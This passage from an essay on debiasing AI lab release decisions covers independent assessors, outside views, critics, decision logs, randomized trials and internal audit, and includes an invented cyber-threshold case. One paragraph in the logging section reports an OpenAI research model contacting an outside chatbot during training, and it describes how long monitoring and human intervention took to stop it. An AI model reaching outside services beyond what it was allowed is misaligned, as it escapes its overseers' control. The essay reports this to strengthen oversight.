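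King's experiment, *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, casts doubt on the word "impossibility". The bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to groups that socially pressured them to follow the group's goals. A lab could try to apply this by giving its assessors their own department, leader and professional standards, so that approving a weak argument would embarrass them in front of people whose respect they want.

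The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had such a group, the Professional Standards Group. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recall that the firm's founder once refused a client's request, saying he would not agree for all the money in the city of Chicago. Decades later, the group lost influence to the firm's salesmen, and new employees learned that Andersen was a business partner to its clients. Pressure from a group helps only while its goals differ from the company's and its members can overrule the people who bring in the money.

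### Whether people without a stake know enough

The strongest reason to keep interested people involved is that they often understand the subject best. The engineer who built a filter may be the only person who knows that it fails on very long questions. In the California banks, board turnover did not have the effect that turnover among senior managers had. This may be because directors knew too little about individual loans, though they also had less to do with managing them.

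Whether knowledge or independence matters more depends on the kind of error each group makes. Suppose the true chance that testers will get past the filter is 30%. Insiders' estimates average 20% because they lean toward the answer they want, but they know the system well, so their estimates have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. Outsiders' estimates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 10² + 5² = 125 for an insider and 15² = 225 for an outsider, so the company would do better to ask one insider than one outsider.

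Averaging several estimates changes the answer, because it reduces the scatter but not the shared bias:

| Expected squared error | One person | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 125 | 108 |
| Outsiders whose errors are unrelated | 225 | 75 |
| Outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 225 | 150 |

Three outsiders give better estimates than three insiders if the outsiders' mistakes are unrelated, but not if they have read the same papers and share the same misconceptions. A company that replaces its experts with disinterested people from a single institution could therefore end up with worse estimates, even if it removes all the bias from self-interest.

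The company can divide the work between the engineer and people without a stake. The engineer can explain the filter, hand over the failed tests and correct factual errors in a draft, while the others make the estimate. The engineer should also write down their own estimate before seeing the assessors'. If the engineer says 10% and the assessors say 30%, someone should ask the engineer which fact explains the difference. If the engineer names one, the assessors can check it and change their figure if the engineer is right. If the engineer can say only that outsiders don't understand the system, the company should use the assessors' figure for the decision and test the disputed part of the filter.

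## Combining the practices for one decision at an AI lab and testing whether they work

A lab that gets its estimate from people with no stake in the decision should still decide how it will use the estimate before seeing it. The order of the practices therefore matters, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on June 15. Under its safety framework, a model needs stronger safeguards once it can break into well-protected computer networks without human help. Adding them would delay the release by ten weeks. The lab has to decide whether the model has crossed this threshold.

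### One decision from April to September

The lab counts the threshold as crossed if the model can get into at least 3 of 10 practice networks, using whatever tools outside testers choose to give it. Those testers can't finish before September 30, so in June the lab has to rely on an estimate. Three assessors who work outside the release team make the estimate, and their bonuses don't depend on the release date.

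| Date | Step | Hours | What goes on record | Assessors' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | The safety lead drafts a decision rule and the board approves it | 6 | Delay if the estimate is 20% or more; a list of similar past cases | None yet |
| April 14 | The assessors and six members of the release team write private forecasts | 5 | Nine dated probabilities | 8% |
| May 3 | The lab finishes its own test | Routine | The model got into 1 of 10 networks | 4% |
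| May 5 | An analyst works out the outside view | 12 | 3 of 15 similar models later crossed the line | 12% |
| May 6 | The chief executive logs a provisional decision | 1 | Release on June 15, with reasons | 12% |
| May 14 | Two critics from another department submit a written case | 60 | Four attempts ran out of time | 16% |
| May 28 | An outside reviewer reports | 160 | With more time, the model got into a second network | 40% |
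| June 1 | The chief executive answers each finding in writing | 10 | One factual correction | 35% |
| June 3 | The chief executive applies the rule | 6 | Delay until August 24 | 35% |

The release team's forecasts averaged 3%, well below the assessors' 8%. After the lab's own test, the assessors went down to 4%.

The outside view raised the estimate again. In April the lab had listed 15 earlier models that fell short of a threshold in its own tests. Testers with better tools later pushed three of them (20%) over that threshold. The lab had no record of how accurate its assessors were, so it gave their 4% and the 20% equal weight, which produced an estimate of 12%. The chief executive provisionally decided to release the model and sent this decision only to the board's secretary, so that it wouldn't influence the critics or the assessors.

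The critics read the logs of the nine failed attempts and found that in four of them the model was still making progress when its eight hours ran out. The reviewer reran those four with 48 hours each, and the model got into one more network, bringing the total to two. That was still short of three, but the lab's test had clearly understated what the model could do. The chief executive then pointed out that somebody had left a weak password on the second network by mistake. The reviewer confirmed this, and the assessors lowered their estimate from 40% to 35%.

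In September the outside testers got the model into four networks. A June release would have been a mistake.

### Which steps stopped the mistake

The reviewer's report took the estimate past 20%, but it would not have done so by itself. Between May 6 and June 3, the evidence raised the odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false) from 12:88 to 35:65, nearly fourfold. If the lab had skipped the outside view, the same evidence would have raised the estimate from 4% to only 14%.

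| Step left out | Final estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | Delay |
| Decision rule | 35% | Up to the chief executive |
| Outside view | 14% | Release |
| Critics, if the reviewer finds the unfinished attempts anyway | 28% | Delay |
| Outside reviewer | 16% | Release |

The delay depended on the outside view, even though that view did not change the provisional decision. The rule mattered too, because a 35% chance that the model has reached the threshold still means it is probably below it, and without a rule a chief executive could sincerely have called that good enough.

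This arithmetic assumes that each finding is separate evidence. If short time limits also explain why the lab underestimated its earlier models, the 20% already reflects part of what the critics found, and the estimate should rise by less. The figures are invented, so they can't show how often each step would help a real lab.

### What to drop when time is short

The steps took about 260 hours, apart from the routine test. A lab in a hurry should drop the critics' written case first, as long as the outside reviewer gets the original logs. The case takes 60 hours and overlaps with much of the outside review, and appointed critics seem least persuasive when everyone already prefers the same answer. If no reviewer is available, the lab should keep the critics.

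The next way to save time is to narrow the review to the claim on which the conclusion most depends, which here is that eight hours were enough. Dropping the rule, the forecasts, the outside view and the provisional log would save only 24 hours in total.

The lab should write down this order in April, because by late May a team under pressure will find plausible reasons to drop whichever step looks most likely to delay the release. The rule should also cover what happens if a reviewer can't finish by June 15. For example, the lab could wait, or release the model only to a few vetted customers.

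### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI describes a process with several of the same parts. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

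A model can do harm long before its release. Once staff start using it, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. The lab in the example should therefore also run at least the 24-hour version of its procedure before staff use begins.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is, and it gives critics and reviewers something definite to challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyze this way than aviation or nuclear power.

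OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the 20% rule is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Before testing a model, the company sets the scores that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The final finding also reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a good safeguard against interest-driven belief, because uncertainty then counts against the release. But people who want a release may find it easier to believe they have ruled this out. A stated probability would make the standard easier to check.

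OpenAI applied its thresholds in public that summer. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Outsiders can see that the judgment moved toward the answer that was more burdensome for OpenAI. They would learn more from a log showing how likely OpenAI thought this was in August and which test changed its estimate.

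OpenAI has also answered outside reviewers in writing. When they reviewed how it had tested gpt-oss, a release whose weights anyone can download, it recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reviewers' pay never depends on their results, but the company must approve what they publish. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its work from inside the company. The arrangements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

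### The survey of 1,048 business decisions

The best-known evidence for combining such practices comes from *The case for behavioral strategy*, a 2010 McKinsey Quarterly article by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony. They asked managers about 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, such as acquisitions and new products. The managers rated how much they had used each of 17 practices. Eight concerned analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

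After adjusting for industry, region and company size, Lovallo and Sibony found that process explained six times as much of the variation in results as analysis did. Decisions in the top quarter for process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter. For analysis, the difference was 5.3 points, so the gap between the two is much smaller on this measure than sixfold. Good process and good analysis also tended to go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

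The larger problem is that the managers described the process after making the decision, and many probably knew how it had turned out. Suppose frank debate has no effect and half of all decisions succeed, but managers remember a frank debate in 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Then, because of memory alone, the success rate will be 60% for decisions with a remembered debate and 40% for the rest.

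The comparison also favored process, because Lovallo and Sibony chose process practices they already believed worked, whereas their questions about analysis measured its quantity and detail. Well-run companies may also hold better debates and, for unrelated reasons, make better investments. McKinsey, the consultancy that published the survey, sells advice on how to make decisions, so it had an interest in the result. The survey is a reason to test these practices, but the 6.9 points aren't a reliable estimate of what a lab would gain.

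### Logging decisions and counting reversals

A lab can avoid the memory problem by recording each decision as it happens. The log needs one line before the first step and one after each later step. Each line gives the date, the current choice, the probability and the reason for any change. A reversal is a final decision that differs from the provisional one. In the invented case, the log would show a single reversal, on May 28.

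Exact times can also help show where a delay occurred. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a way to contact an outside chatbot during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after someone had started looking. OpenAI's new control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order.

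A count of reversals should also be compared with the total number of decisions that went through the process. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. This looks like a reversal, but outsiders don't know how many other releases went through the same process without one.

Reversals are effects at the third level, but a lab can also reverse a good decision, so it needs to score the forecasts. In the invented case, the release team's 3% forecast gets a worse Brier score (0.94) than the assessors' final 35% (0.42). One case can't show whether a step made people more accurate or only more cautious, so the lab has to score many cases.

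### A randomized test

Even a good log can't show what would have happened without the practice. An executive who changes their mind after reading the critics' case might have done so anyway after another week's thought. To find out, the lab has to choose at random which decisions to use the practice on.

A lab makes too few release decisions to test whether critics change them. If a lab assigned critics to 20 of 40 releases, it might see five reversals with critics and one without. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.18 for this result, meaning that if critics made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven almost one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between reversal rates of 5% and 25%, the lab would need roughly 60 decisions in each group, which would take 20 years at six releases a year.

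Labs make many smaller decisions, such as whether a filter is ready for staff to try, whether a repair has worked, or whether an AI agent may use a new tool. A lab with ten of these a month could finish in a year:

1. The decision-maker logs a provisional choice and a probability for an outcome that somebody can check within weeks.
2. Someone outside the team then draws lots. Half the decisions get a critic. The others get the same extra time without one, because a pause might help by itself.
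3. The decision-maker logs a final choice and probability.
4. A person who doesn't know which decisions had a critic settles the outcomes.
5. The lab compares the two groups' reversals, Brier scores and signed errors. A decision stays in its assigned group even if the critic never turned up, because the teams that skip critics are probably the ones in the greatest hurry.

The lab can test the outside view at the same time by drawing separate lots to choose which decisions get it. About a quarter of the decisions would get both practices, a quarter neither, and the rest only one. The lab could then measure the effect of each practice separately, which was not possible for the changes in the Gujarat audit experiment.

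Major decisions should always get the full procedure, so the test can't include them. This is the test's main limitation, because people have less reason to fool themselves about a small filter than about a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The lab can check whether critics help less when the team has more at stake, but it will have to guess about the largest decisions. Managers may also anticipate critics' objections even when they don't get a critic, which would make the practice look less useful than it is.

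### Giving the test to internal auditors

The people who run the critics' program shouldn't also judge whether it works. An internal audit team is a better choice. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that such a team assesses a company's risk management, reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. Without such a team, part-time directors depend on what executives tell them, and a head of research whose career would benefit from a release may play down its risks.

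*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function in which a chief audit executive plans what to examine over the next year and the board approves the plan. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions, including release decisions. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a small permanent team that hires outside specialists, because its staff can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. They suggest annual audits for decision-making, which changes slowly, and reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

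The randomized test would fit into such a plan. The auditors would keep the logs where managers can't alter them, do the random assignment, settle the forecasts and report the results to the board. They would also check a sample of decisions to see whether the critics received the full test results. At an hour per decision, 120 decisions would take about 15 working days. In the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, a single audit of how a company tests for dangerous cyber abilities takes 100 working days.

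Internal auditors are still employees, so they may not be fully independent. Gomez and colleagues warn against letting people audit controls they recently helped to design. The lab should also avoid paying auditors in its own stock, and the board could have an outside statistician repeat the analysis from the original logs. Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that internal audit helps. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts thought that labs building highly general AI should have an internal audit team, but the survey did not test whether such teams work.

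### Signs that a practice has become a ceremony

A company can follow every step on paper while the work itself goes undone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unrepaired, as Gomez and colleagues recount. Lovallo and Sibony warn of the "perfunctory debate" that executives stage to justify a choice the boss has already made. Auditors can look for several signs:

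- **Late documents.** The critics submitted their case after the company had announced the release date.
- **Estimates just under the line.** If the rule requires a delay at 20% and the final estimates are often 18% or 19%, people may be working backward from the rule.
- **Cheap agreement.** Managers accept most findings, but none of the accepted ones costs time or money.
- **Interchangeable answers.** A reply to one model's critics would fit any other model.
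- **Convenient gaps.** Teams skip steps most often for the products that matter most to revenue.
- **Unscored forecasts.** The settling date has passed and nobody has checked who was right.

Checklists can also become routine. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote 12 questions to help executives examine both a team's recommendation and how the team reached it. A team that knows the questions can prepare good answers, so auditors should also ask to see the rejected alternatives and the dates on the files.

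A lack of reversals is weaker evidence that a practice isn't working than it seems, because a practice that reverses one decision in ten still has about a 12% chance of reversing none in 20. If auditors find no reversals, they should check whether the estimates moved at all. If critics and reviewers have examined 20 decisions and nobody's probability has changed by even a percentage point, the practice is almost certainly being done only for show.
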